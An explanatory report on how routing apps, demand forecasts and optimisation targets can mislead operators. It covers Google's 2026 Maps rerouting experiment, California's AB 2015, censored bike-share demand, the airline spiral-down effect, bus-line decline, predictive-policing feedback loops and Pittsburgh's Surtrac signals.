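In Milan, emissions were 19–22% lower with full adoption of Google Maps or any of the TomTom services than without apps. In Rome, four of the six services increased emissions, by 0.5% (TomTom's fastest routes) to 9.1% (Bing Maps). The researchers suggest that the difference depends on where the apps send drivers. In Florence, the apps moved traffic to a large road with spare capacity, while in Rome they added cars to roads that were already busy.

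The paper gives a general threshold of 60–80% adoption, beyond which the environmental benefits vanish for most services, but its own results fit that range poorly. Four services in Rome did best at 40% adoption or less, and four in Milan kept improving up to full adoption. A city would have to simulate its own roads to find its threshold. Another simulation, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), found that traffic improved when 30–60% of users followed routes that change with conditions.

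Eco-routing has the same problem as the other services because it still plans each trip separately. TomTom's eco option weighs travel time against fuel use, but if many drivers receive the same economical route, they slow each other down and burn more fuel than the app predicted.

Lower route diversity is not always harmful. The researchers repeated the simulation on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all the traffic had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed the fastest route, even though they used fewer streets. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle of the grid and the emissions savings levelled off. The harm came from congestion where the streams crossed, so the number of streets in use only partly measures it.

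These results may also help explain why Google's own simulation was more favourable. Arora and colleagues estimated that Google Maps users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO₂ emissions. Among users given a different route from their original one, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter, and Cornacchia and colleagues also found that apps usually reduced emissions in light traffic. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once congestion returned, but in the Italian simulations, whether savings grew with congestion depended on the city and on how many people used the apps.

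The Italian study did not use live traffic data. The researchers asked each service for routes on future dates, so the routes reflected typical conditions, not the jams that developed in the simulation. They think their results are therefore an underestimate, because in reality apps and drivers keep reacting to each other. That is plausible for apps that react to outdated traffic data, but live information could also steer drivers away from crowded roads, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

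### Traffic on residential streets

In the Italian simulations, the apps moved traffic onto highways and other major roads. Many complaints about navigation apps concern the opposite effect, cut-through traffic, in which drivers leave a main road and use local streets as a shortcut. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, also describes the apps as spreading congestion across the network.

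The disagreement is partly about what drivers would do without an app. In the simulation, drivers without one misjudged the travel time on every street at random, so they scattered over the city. An article in The Atlantic, excerpted in Slashdot's *Mapping Apps Like Waze, Google Maps, and Apple Maps May Make Traffic*, argues that most real drivers used to stay on freeways and other main roads because they did not know the alternatives. An app that shows those drivers every back street will spread traffic out. The simulation also modelled typical traffic, without the crashes and roadworks that give an app the most reason to send people off the highway.

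*A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) cites estimates that 98% of roads are underused and that 16% of routes by highway have a quicker alternative. But planners meant some of those roads to be quiet, and a navigation app that compares only travel times will count them as spare capacity, even a street outside a school.

Fremont, a city in the San Francisco Bay Area, has tried to reduce the traffic that navigation apps send through its streets. Its engineers watch the apps at peak times to see where they direct drivers. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* reports that, when its crew visited, Waze was directing drivers off Interstate 680, along residential streets and past Mission San Jose High School at about three o'clock, as students were leaving. In another test, Google Maps estimated that commuters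 could cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes.

If 300 drivers an hour accepted an offer like that, they would save 20 hours in total, and a car would pass each house on the shortcut every 12 seconds. An app that minimises travel time counts the 20 hours saved but not the noise, the wait to cross the road or the wear on the surface. The residents are bystanders to these trips, even if they use the same app for their own.

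Fremont put up a new traffic sign and reported it to Waze through the Connected Citizens Program, in which cities exchange details of closures and signs for anonymous traffic data. KALW (2017) reported that Waze soon stopped sending drivers to the street. Google Maps took more than three months to register the same sign, even though Google owned Waze. A city that relies on reporting signs to apps therefore has to follow up with every app its drivers use.

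The change in Waze's directions does not show how much quieter the street became. Some drivers had already learned the shortcut and no longer needed the app. The app might have sent others down the next street, because it selects the fastest route without the restricted road. Cities can also change the road itself. Los Angeles made the steep, narrow Baxter Street one-way after apps turned it into a commuter shortcut, according to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative news site. Such a change also forces residents to take longer routes home.

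### The Google Maps experiment

*Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, published in *Nature Cities* in June 2026, reports Google's attempt to use its app to relieve congestion directly. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe the study as the first large one of its kind on real roads.

The experiment ran for six months in ten large US cities, including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago and Atlanta. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments that were regularly congested. They then changed the routing software so that it treated these segments as slower or less desirable than they were. If another route had a similar travel time and used similar types of road, the app recommended that one instead.

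If the app in the two-road example adds a one-minute penalty to the main road, it will send a driver onto an alternative that is 40 seconds slower, but not onto one that is three minutes slower. The size of the penalty therefore limits how many drivers the app diverts and how much time each of them can lose.

The researchers switched the new routing on for the whole city one day and off the next. They did not split drivers into two groups on the same day because both groups would have shared the same roads, so drivers given normal routes would also have benefited from the diversions. The new routing changed the recommended route on fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed.

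| Roads | Effect of the new routing |
|---|---|
| Targeted congested segments | Speed up about 2%, fuel consumption rate down 0.5–1.0% |
| All affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic | Speed up about 0.35% |
| All affected segments in the morning and afternoon peaks | Speed up about 0.5% |

These figures are medians averaged across cities. The researchers used a statistical model that makes a separate estimate for each city and hour but also draws on data from the others, so that a city with few observations does not produce an extreme result. Arora and Kreidieh describe the improvements as statistically significant, and say the estimates for all affected roads are more spread out than those for the targeted segments but still positive.

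The effect was largest in Los Angeles, where speeds on the targeted roads rose by about 4.6%. RedState reports that they rose by 3.3% in Atlanta after the app moved some drivers from Interstate 85, which runs through the centre, to Interstate 285, which circles the city. Google's map of the Atlanta results shows traffic leaving the central highway and spreading over many outer roads, each of which gained fewer cars than the highway lost. This spreading, the reverse of the concentration in the Italian simulations, came from changing how the app compared routes.

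Drivers diverted by Google Maps took about 30 seconds longer on average than they would have on the fastest route, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. In San Francisco, some of them took Interstate 280 instead of Highway 101, and those who stayed on Highway 101 saved 30 seconds or more. If 2% of drivers each lose 30 seconds, the average loss across all drivers is 0.6 seconds, which an average gain of one second for everyone else would outweigh.

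The gains were also small. RedState reports time savings of 0.69% on the affected roads and 0.25% for the average trip, without explaining how the two figures are related. On a 40-minute trip, they would amount to 17 and 6 seconds respectively. According to the same article, the paper says that users were unlikely to notice the changes, and day-to-day variation in commute length is 40 times as large. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who was not involved, told reporters that the experiment supported an old idea in traffic engineering that removing a few cars from a road close to its limit can bring a noticeable improvement. The results are better evidence that removing a few cars saves time than that drivers would notice.

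iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out that the researchers projected the annual environmental benefit as if the routing had become permanent, rather than measuring it. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per city each year. The unwire.hk report puts the figure at more than 1,000 tonnes, about as much as 200 cars emit in a year. The projection assumes that people would not drive more on the faster roads.

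### Notice to drivers and cities

RedState complains that Google did not tell drivers on which days the app was using the new routing, and so decided for them that losing 30 seconds was acceptable. iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that the company also declined to tell the news site SFGate whether local authorities had known about the test. Cornacchia and colleagues had written that large experiments on real roads would require drivers' explicit consent and coordination with cities.

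The researchers reply that drivers could ignore the recommended route or use another app. That is true, but a driver who believes the first route shown is the fastest has no reason to do either. Drivers were also unlikely to notice a 30-second difference. The reply works better against the charge that Google forced drivers to take detours than against the charge that it did not tell them about the detours.

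Secrecy does have one advantage for an experiment. If Google had announced the treatment days, some drivers might have changed their departure time or their app, and the results would have mixed the effect of the routing with the effect of the announcement. A general notice before the six months began, without dates, would have avoided most of this problem and let cities warn Google about roads unsuitable for extra traffic.

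The same people may have been delayed repeatedly. The app applied the penalty to every trip through a targeted segment, so it could have given a commuter with a suitable alternative the slower route on most treatment days. Rotating the slower routes among drivers would have spread the lost time, but it would have made the software more complicated and perhaps the routes less predictable.

RedState also objects that outsiders cannot check the results. Every author works or has worked for Google Research, and the company released its statistical code but keeps the trip data confidential. The paper passed peer review at Nature Cities. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they cannot repeat the calculation without the data.

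### Displaced traffic and induced demand

The researchers cite an average gain of 0.35% across all affected segments, including the roads that received the extra cars, as evidence that the diversions did not simply move jams to other roads. Arora and Kreidieh add that the outer roads maintained higher speeds and lower emissions even with more vehicles.

This is good evidence that the experiment did not just relocate congestion, but individual streets may have become slower without it showing in the average. Speed measurements also miss some effects on residents, since 50 more cars an hour could pass a house at the same 30 miles an hour and make the street noisier. The app's preference for similar types of road should have reduced the risk for residential streets, because a highway trip would normally have moved to another highway. Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer for San Francisco, told reporters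 that apps sometimes still send cars onto residential streets and others unsuited to through traffic. In his view, cities can only really reduce pollution and delay by having fewer vehicles on the road, which is why San Francisco gives priority to public transport, walking, cycling and shared rides.

Induced demand, the extra driving that follows when a road becomes faster, takes longer to appear. Commuters may switch from the train to driving, leave at a busier hour, or accept jobs further away. According to LAist, Matthew Turner of Brown University and other researchers have found that congestion relief is temporary, whether a city builds new lanes or spreads traffic over different streets.

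In the two-road example, the change from the original jam to the user equilibrium cut the trip from 40 minutes to 37.1. If each minute saved attracts 20 new drivers, traffic settles at 1,044 cars and a trip of 37.8 minutes, and the original drivers lose about a fifth of the time they had saved. If each minute saved attracts 200 new drivers, traffic settles at 1,148 cars and 39.3 minutes, and the original drivers lose about three-quarters of their saving. The new drivers benefit because they can now make a trip that they prefer to what they did before, but the city gets more emissions.

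Alexandre Bayen of Berkeley, a co-author of the experiment, answered this objection in unwire.hk's report. He said the team deliberately made only marginal changes, large enough to help overall but too small to persuade many more people to drive. A small improvement will attract few new cars, but in the two-road calculation the new drivers cancel the same share of the saving whatever its size, because their number rises in proportion to the minutes saved. His argument works fully only if people do not respond at all to savings they cannot notice, which is possible with savings of a few seconds.

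The experiment alternated days of faster roads with days of normal routing, so commuters never had several months of better traffic on which to base a decision about a car or a job. The speeds that Google measured therefore exclude most of the effect of induced demand, and the long-term benefit of permanent routing could be smaller than 0.35%.

Before the experiment, Bayen told ABC7 News that apps should have to cooperate with government traffic agencies for everyone's benefit. The experiment showed that an app could improve traffic for people who do not use it, but Google chose the roads and the size of the diversions. A public agency might have made different choices, such as excluding roads near schools or accepting a smaller gain in speed in return for less noise.

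### California's AB 2015

California has ordered a study of how navigation apps affect its roads. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2015 (Chapter 207, Statutes of 2026), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, on 14 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2015* (2026) requires the state's Department of Transportation, Caltrans, to run a pilot study in one region that it selects, in consultation with the Transportation Agency and regional and local authorities.

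The legislature reduced the bill's scope before passing it. The version described in Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2015* (2026), an analysis from April, called for a comprehensive study of state highways and local roads by 1 January 2028. Caltrans now has until 1 January 2029, and the law expires on 1 January 2033, according to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*, a report in a Peruvian newspaper. Caltrans must examine:

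- whether apps move cars from state highways to local roads, and how this changes the distance people drive
- how the extra traffic affects road surfaces and maintenance costs
- changes in crashes and near misses, including on "slow streets", where cities try to reduce speeds and give priority to people on foot or bicycles
- effects on the response times of police, fire and ambulance services

The law does not require any app to change its routes. Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2026) describes it as a way to stop apps from sending cut-through traffic onto slow streets, but that was the aim of an earlier version of the bill. The study may recommend such rules later. El Comercio mentions possible requirements to share data with local governments, follow local access and weight limits, and put safety and lower emissions ahead of small time savings.

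Data sharing is only a possible later requirement, so Caltrans may have to work from traffic counts, without records of the routes the apps recommended. It could request routes from the apps at regular intervals, as Fremont's engineers do by hand, and compare them with the traffic that follows.

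## Forecasts trained only on the demand that was served

Caltrans can count the cars on its roads, but a bike-share operator has no similar count of the people who walk up to a docking station with no bikes and leave. Its records contain only completed rentals, so they miss this unmet demand, which is called censored demand. An operator who plans from these records can end up cutting service where people want more of it.

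### A bike station that runs out

Suppose 50 people want a bike from a station on half of all mornings and 150 on the other half, so average demand is 100. Nobody returns a bike until the evening. Each month, the operator sets the station's morning stock to the average number of rentals per morning it recorded the month before.

The operator starts with 100 bikes. It records 50 rentals on quiet mornings and 100 on busy ones, when the last 50 people find the station empty. The average is 75, so the operator stocks 75 bikes the next month.

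| Month | Bikes stocked | Average rentals recorded | People without a bike on a busy morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 62.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 56.25 | 53.1 | 93.75 |
| Long run | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With S bikes in stock, the recorded average is (50 + S)/2, so the gap between the stock and 50 halves every month. At 50, the stock stops changing, because the station records 50 rentals every morning, as forecast. The operator sees steady demand, no idle bikes and no forecasting error, while half the people who want a bike go without one.

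Leaving out the incomplete records from mornings when the station ran out does not correct the estimate. The station runs out on busy mornings, so only the quiet ones remain and the estimate falls to 50 at once.

Even the true average is not enough to decide how many bikes to stock. Each bike from the 51st to the 150th finds a rider on half of mornings, so it is worth supplying if a ride is worth more than twice the cost of supplying it for a morning. The operator therefore has to know how often busy mornings occur and how many people come. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model*, note that many studies still use recorded rentals as a stand-in for demand.

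### The spiral-down effect in airline bookings

Airline sales records can mislead in a similar way even when every customer gets a seat. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) describe how wrong assumptions about customers can, over time, reduce full-fare sales, the number of seats reserved for full-fare customers, and revenue. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) had already described the mechanism in a short conference paper with the same title.

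An airline with two fares chooses a protection level, the number of seats it holds back for full-fare customers. It stops selling cheap tickets when only that many seats remain. Under a standard formula, Littlewood's rule, the airline protects one more seat as long as

full fare × chance of selling that seat at the full fare > cheap fare.

If a cheap ticket costs half as much as a full-fare one, the airline keeps reserving seats for full-fare passengers until the chance of selling the next seat at full fare falls to 50%. To apply this rule, airlines forecast full-fare demand from past sales.

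Some customers will pay the full fare only if no cheap tickets are left, so full-fare sales depend on the protection level. Treating full-fare demand as fixed is therefore a mistake.

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 90 customers, who arrive one after another. A full-fare ticket costs $200 and a cheap one $100. One customer in five always buys a full-fare ticket, and the others buy a cheap one if they can. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the airline reserves as many seats for full-fare sales as it sold at full fare on the last flight.

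| Flight | Seats protected | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | $18,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 82 | $17,200 |
| 3 | 82 | 76 | $16,560 |
| 4 | 76 | 70 | $16,050 |
| Long run | 50 | 50 | $14,000 |

The first flight has no cheap tickets, so everyone pays the full fare. The airline concludes that full-fare demand is 90 and releases ten seats at the lower price. Eight of the first ten customers on the next flight buy cheap tickets, full-fare sales fall to 82, and the airline releases more seats.

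Every customer in this example gets a seat, so correcting for sold-out flights would change nothing. Kleywegt and colleagues make the same point with a revenue manager who keeps counting customers after the last seat is sold, but whose count still depends on how many cheap tickets were on sale.

The paper's own example ends much worse. The cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, and the best choice is to protect 95 of the 100 seats for full-fare passengers. A manager who trusted the wrong model and never updated it would protect 70. In ten simulated runs of 2,000 flights, a manager who updated it after each flight started by protecting 100 seats and drifted towards zero, the worst possible level. Cheap seats nearly always sell out in this example, so full-fare sales can rarely exceed the number of protected seats, and the manager sees no reason in the sales records to protect more.

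Updating from sales can work. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, Van Ryzin and McGill used the optimality conditions of the standard booking model to prove that adjusting protection levels directly, according to how often certain seats fill, reaches the best levels. But when customers switch between fares, a similar step-by-step adjustment can move the levels in the wrong direction.

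The evidence for the spiral consists of proofs and simulations. Kleywegt and colleagues also say that some practitioners knew of the effect, but do not estimate how much any real airline lost. The airline itself loses the revenue, so it has a reason to look for the error, while flexible customers get cheaper tickets.

### A bus line that loses its passengers

A similar loop on a bus line mainly harms passengers. *A model of the vicious cycle of a bus line* (Bar-Yosef, Martens and Benenson, 2013) describes an operator who responds to low ridership by running fewer buses. Waits become longer, and some passengers switch to cars. Ridership falls again and the operator cuts more buses, until almost all the remaining passengers are captive riders, who have no other way to travel.

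In the model, the operator reviews the service every three months and matches the number of buses to the number of riders. The share of potential passengers who use the line changes as follows:

next X = g + (1 − g) × W(T / X).

- X is the share who ride now.
- g is the share of captive riders.
- T is the time between buses if everyone rode. The actual gap is T / X, so it doubles when ridership halves.
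- W is the share of the other passengers who would accept that gap.

Bar-Yosef and colleagues took W from passenger surveys. In one, only 10% of respondents would wait more than 15 minutes for a free transfer between buses.

The line has two stable outcomes if it has 1,250 potential passengers, 20% of them captive, and runs one bus for every 50 riders. Either 21% of potential passengers ride or 86% do, and the tipping point between them is 44%, or about 11 buses. An operator who starts with 10 buses will end up with about 5, while one who starts with 12 will end up with 21 or 22. The ridership forecast is accurate at both outcomes, and an operator at one can't tell from its records that the other exists.

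The number of potential passengers also matters. If 20% of them are captive, a line with fewer than about 1,100 always shrinks in this model, and one with more than about 1,700 always grows. Smaller buses can help because the same number of riders then justifies more frequent service.

The surveys are real, but the spiral is a calculation that assumes fares, the cost of driving and everything else stay constant. Bar-Yosef and colleagues cite Berlin as evidence that an operator can reverse the spiral. The city's bus operator ran more buses on its main lines, cut service on others and improved its marketing, and total ridership and revenue rose. Because the network still received large subsidies, Bar-Yosef and colleagues could not tell whether the busy lines would have kept their passengers without them.

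Pandey and Lehe (2024), in *Congestive mode-switching and economies of scale on a bus route*, extend the theory to include road congestion and again find that several outcomes may be stable when the fleet depends on ridership. Like the earlier model, theirs shows that a spiral is possible but not how often real lines go through one.

Bar-Yosef and colleagues complained in 2013 that nearly all transport planning agencies forecast travel demand as though it hardly depended on future services. A planner using such an open-loop forecast would treat the falling ridership on the ten-bus line as a change in what people want and recommend another cut.

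### Police patrols and the urn model

Predictive policing software has a similar gap in its data, because officers discover crime only where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use a simple mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* to work out how far this can distort patrols. At the time, police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using PredPol, which assumed that a crime, like an earthquake, temporarily makes others nearby more likely.

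The model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls that represent the crime records:

1. The urn starts with red balls for past crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B.
2. Each morning, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.

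Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A on about 90% of days and finds about 90% of the recorded crime there, which seems to confirm the original records. The final share of red balls is random but averages 90%, and further patrolling does not tend to move it towards 50%, the share that would reflect the equal crime rates. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

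When the crime rates differ, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime, however small the difference. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. B gains balls slightly faster, and each new ball makes the next visit to B more likely.

If each colour starts with ten balls and growth follows its average path, B's share reaches 60% only after about 37 years of daily patrols. With rates this close, the starting records and early luck would affect patrols far more than the runaway growth would.

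The concentration is faster when the rates differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. If patrols had followed the true rates, 56.7% would have gone to the first area. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and within 1,000 simulated days essentially all patrols were going to the first area.

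That result depends on officers being the only source of records. Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight and both reflect true crime rates, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. In a real city, the size of the problem would depend on how much of the data came from patrols and how evenly residents reported crime. Ensign and colleagues did not measure either in a working deployment. When they ran PredPol's forecasting method on simulated crime, its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true shares of crime, even with many resident reports.

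Their correction is to discard discoveries in proportion to how often police visit. Over 1,000 days with a 10% crime rate in both areas, an officer who spends 900 days in A and 100 in B records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The system then drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine in each. In general, if p is the share of patrols sent to A, the expected number of new records per day is

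- A: p × (A's crime rate) × (1 − p)
- B: (1 − p) × (B's crime rate) × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both lines, so the records grow in proportion to the true rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right split, and the corrected PredPol forecasts fluctuated around it.

The correction can be applied without access to the software's internal workings, but in this example it discards 82 of 100 records. Weighting each record by one divided by its area's share of patrols would keep them all, but a few crimes in a rarely visited area would then strongly affect the forecast. Neither version helps if police never visit an area. Both also assume that an officer is equally likely to notice and record the same offence in either area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might fail if this assumption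 is wrong.

### Estimating demand from incomplete records

A bike-share operator can try to estimate how many would-be riders its records omit. Yang and colleagues do this from how long bikes stay at a station before someone rents them. If a bike returned to an empty station is rented after 30 seconds on average, people are probably arriving at about 120 an hour. If only 100 bikes an hour are returned there, counting rentals alone would put demand at 100.

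The method treats bikes as a queue waiting for riders. It assumes that riders and bikes arrive at random, each at a steady average rate during the hour. In simulations with 100 bikes and 105 to 195 riders arriving per hour, its average error was below 3%. The simulations used the same assumptions about arrivals, so this was a favourable test.

Yang and colleagues then applied the model to weekday rush hours on Citi Bike, New York's bike-share system, in March and April 2019. They found the most unmet demand in residential areas in the morning and in business districts in the evening, as expected from commuting. The data fitted the model at about 84% of the stations tested, but a good fit does not prove that the estimated number of missing riders is right.

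A correction can also count people twice. Suppose 40 people find one station empty and rent from the next one. The second station's records already include them, so adding 40 to the first station's demand makes the total too high. Rodrigues (2025), in *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling*, tested this with four New York bike hubs. In estimates of demand for the period used to train the models, a standard correction had a slightly larger error than no correction. A model that allowed for people moving between hubs reduced the error by about a quarter.

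How many people go on to a second station depends partly on how far it is. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (2023) cites an estimate that about 80% of bike-share use occurs within 300 metres of a station, so the second station may be too far for many riders.

Researchers cannot check these corrections against true demand, because they would need to know what every potential customer intended. Rodrigues therefore treated recorded rentals as the truth, hid some of them and tested how well each model recovered the hidden ones. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) uses the same approach and acknowledges that the original records are already censored to some extent.

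Correcting a forecast for unserved demand requires little from the operator beyond data and analysis, but riders bear the consequences if the correction is wrong. The correction also requires data from existing service. Rental times can reveal a shortage at a busy station, but there are none to analyse in a neighbourhood that has never had a station.

### Deliberate exploration

An operator can instead measure demand by providing more service than the forecast recommends. At the example station, it could measure true demand by stocking 150 bikes on one morning in ten, chosen at random. Collecting data from 16 such mornings would take more than five months, and the estimated average would typically still be off by about 12 riders.

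The operator would have to calculate the average from those mornings alone. If it included the other 90% of records and kept stocking the overall average, the ordinary stock would settle at 59, compared with 50 if it never supplied extra bikes. The operator would also have to choose the mornings at random, because supplying extra bikes only on days that already look busy would make the average too high.

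On quiet mornings, 100 of the 150 bikes would stand idle. The operator pays to move the bikes, and riders elsewhere have fewer to use if they come from those riders' stations. Police can do the equivalent by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who chose between the two areas at random every day would learn their true crime rates. But random patrols take officers away from places that may need them more and bring more police attention to residents of quiet areas.

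Exploration on a bus line takes longer because former passengers have to discover that the service has improved. Bar-Yosef and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that 0.5% of them try the bus again each day. At that rate, a one-month trial of more frequent buses would win back only 14% of the former passengers whom the new timetable suits, while a year-long trial would win back 84%. An operator who stopped after a month would wrongly conclude that the demand did not exist. A public authority would usually have to pay for the longer trial, but Bar-Yosef and colleagues argue that if a temporary subsidy moved the line past its tipping point, it could reduce the annual cost later.

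### Minimum service levels

A minimum service level stops the decline without requiring a better forecast. If a contract required at least 75 bikes at the example station, the operator would record an average of 62.5 rentals and want to stock fewer, but would have to keep 75. The records would still omit people who found no bike, so the minimum would have to be based on a separate estimate of demand.

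A limit on how long a station may stand empty works better, because it becomes harder to meet as hidden demand grows. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), Citi Bike's contract sets such a limit for about 10% of stations, which may not be completely empty or completely full for more than 3% of the time between 6 a.m. and midnight in any month. That allows about 16 hours in a 30-day month. A station that ran out at 8:30 a.m. and stayed empty until 5 p.m. would exceed the limit on its second such day.

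The contract does not say which stations the rule covers, so riders cannot tell whether it covers theirs. Enforcement has also been weak. The New York City Comptroller's report *Riding Forward* counted 11,000 cases in June and July 2023 in which a station stayed completely empty or full for at least an hour. It put the uncollected fines for failing to redistribute bikes that summer at more than $812,000. Lyft, which runs Citi Bike, is meant to pay for the vans and staff that keep stations usable, but if the city does not collect fines, the burden of the shortage falls on riders instead.

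### Data from outside the system

Surveys and independent counts can include people the service has lost. The Oakland simulations used public health data on drug use because arrest records leave out drug use where police were absent. A bike-share company could similarly send staff to count people who leave an empty station, or ask residents why they do not ride.

This is slow, and the operator or a public agency must pay for it. People may also act differently from what they say in a survey. Bar-Yosef and colleagues therefore compared the waiting-time surveys with observations of college students who could board a bus for 75 cents or wait for a free one on the same route. Those who skipped the paid bus waited 5.8 minutes longer on average, which the researchers judged consistent with the survey answers. But these students were already at the bus stop, so the comparison does not test the answers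 of people who had given up on the bus.

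## Conflicts between the system's target and the people it serves

An operator with an accurate forecast can still make people worse off if its target conflicts with what they want. Better data, such as a count of the people who leave an empty bike station, can correct the forecast but doesn't by itself resolve this conflict. The target may omit something people value, as when a traffic signal counts cars but not pedestrians. The average result may improve while some people end up worse off, which can happen when clinics overbook. The operator may also take control away from people without clearly telling them, which some customers complained about when electricity companies adjusted their thermostats.

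### Traffic signals that counted cars

In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed Surtrac, an adaptive traffic signal system, at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. A small computer at each junction uses cameras to detect approaching vehicles, groups them into platoons, compares possible timings and adjusts the lights every second. It then sends the number, speed and direction of the departing cars to the next junctions. Simek (2022), in *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*, reports that travel times fell by 26% and idling time at red lights by 40%.

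Pedestrians and cyclists, however, noticed they were waiting longer. Simek attributes this mainly to the cameras, which pointed at vehicles. Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018) also mentions early reports from pedestrians stuck at lights optimised for cars. Neither article gives a figure for the extra wait, so the evidence for it consists of complaints, while the system's benefits are reported as precise percentages.

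Surtrac saves drivers time partly by not stopping them for an empty side street, but a pedestrian crossing the main road needs those drivers to stop. In The Pitt News' *traffic signals get smart*, Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling group BikePGH, says that pressing the walk button did not seem to make the lights change sooner, and that in practice this encouraged jaywalking. Jaywalking also hides the problem, because someone who has crossed on red is no longer waiting. A walk button registers the same request for one person as for twenty, so even a signal that counted button presses would underestimate demand.

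Whether traffic signals timed to shorten car waits save time overall depends on how many people walk. Suppose a junction handles 600 cars an hour with an average of 1.2 people in each, and new timings cut the average wait per car from 30 seconds to 18. The 720 people in the cars save 144 minutes. If 400 pedestrians each wait 25 seconds longer, they lose 167 minutes, more than the people in cars save. With 200 pedestrians, the loss is 83 minutes and the junction saves time overall. In both cases the operator reports a 40% cut in the average wait per car.

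Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, describe this kind of omission mathematically. They imagine a well-meaning operator who chooses a system's settings, θ, to serve the public as well as itself. B(θ) is the true public benefit and B̂(θ) is the operator's version of it, which may leave out some people or some of their needs. If the operator chooses θ* using B̂ but would have chosen θ° using B, the change in public benefit is

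ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°).

A negative ΔB means the omission has done harm. For small errors in B̂ and a class of benefit functions with a single peak, the harm grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the omission roughly quadruples the harm.

### How Pittsburgh added pedestrians

The researchers responded to the complaints by adjusting Surtrac to reduce pedestrians' waits, according to Government Technology's *Next Chapter for Smart Cities Is Practical Equitable*. At the city's request, they also developed an upgrade that coordinates the walk signals with the lights for cars. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* uses a preliminary analysis to project a 20–70% increase in walk time, depending on the junction, but a longer walk signal does not guarantee a shorter wait for it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) summarizes the pedestrian upgrade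 but reports results only for the original system: a 40% reduction in vehicles' waiting time and a 20% reduction in emissions.

By 2022 the city planned to measure delay for pedestrians, cyclists and buses as well as for cars and trucks (Thompson-Graves, 2022, *City of Pittsburgh*). Most of its signals were on pedestrian recall, which means the walk signal comes on in every cycle without anyone pressing a button. This guarantees pedestrians a turn but stops cars even when nobody is crossing. The city was therefore testing cameras that detect waiting pedestrians and cancel the walk request if nobody is left at the corner.

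Once the target includes pedestrians, someone has to decide how much their time counts. *On the Regularization of Primal-Dual Dynamics in Time-Dependent Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) varies this weight at a simulated junction, with a target that balances the number of vehicles served against pedestrians' average wait. Raising the weight on pedestrians from 0 to 2 cut their wait by 55%, from 3.13 to 1.40 seconds, and the number of vehicles served by 25%, from 33.6 to 25.1.

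One group's service can improve without worsening the other's, because existing timings may be poor for both. In the same simulation, a conventional timing plan served fewer vehicles and kept pedestrians waiting longer than the plan with a weight of 2. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned policy at eight signals cut waits by up to 52% for vehicles and up to 67% for pedestrians, compared with fixed timings. Demand there reached 6,000 pedestrians and 558 vehicles an hour, so a target based only on vehicles would have left out most of the people using the junctions.

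### How overbooking distributes waiting time

Patients who miss appointments leave doctors idle, so some clinics book two people into the same slot, expecting one of them not to come. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes predictive overbooking, in which a machine learning model first estimates each patient's chance of attending. An optimiser then assigns patients to slots to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

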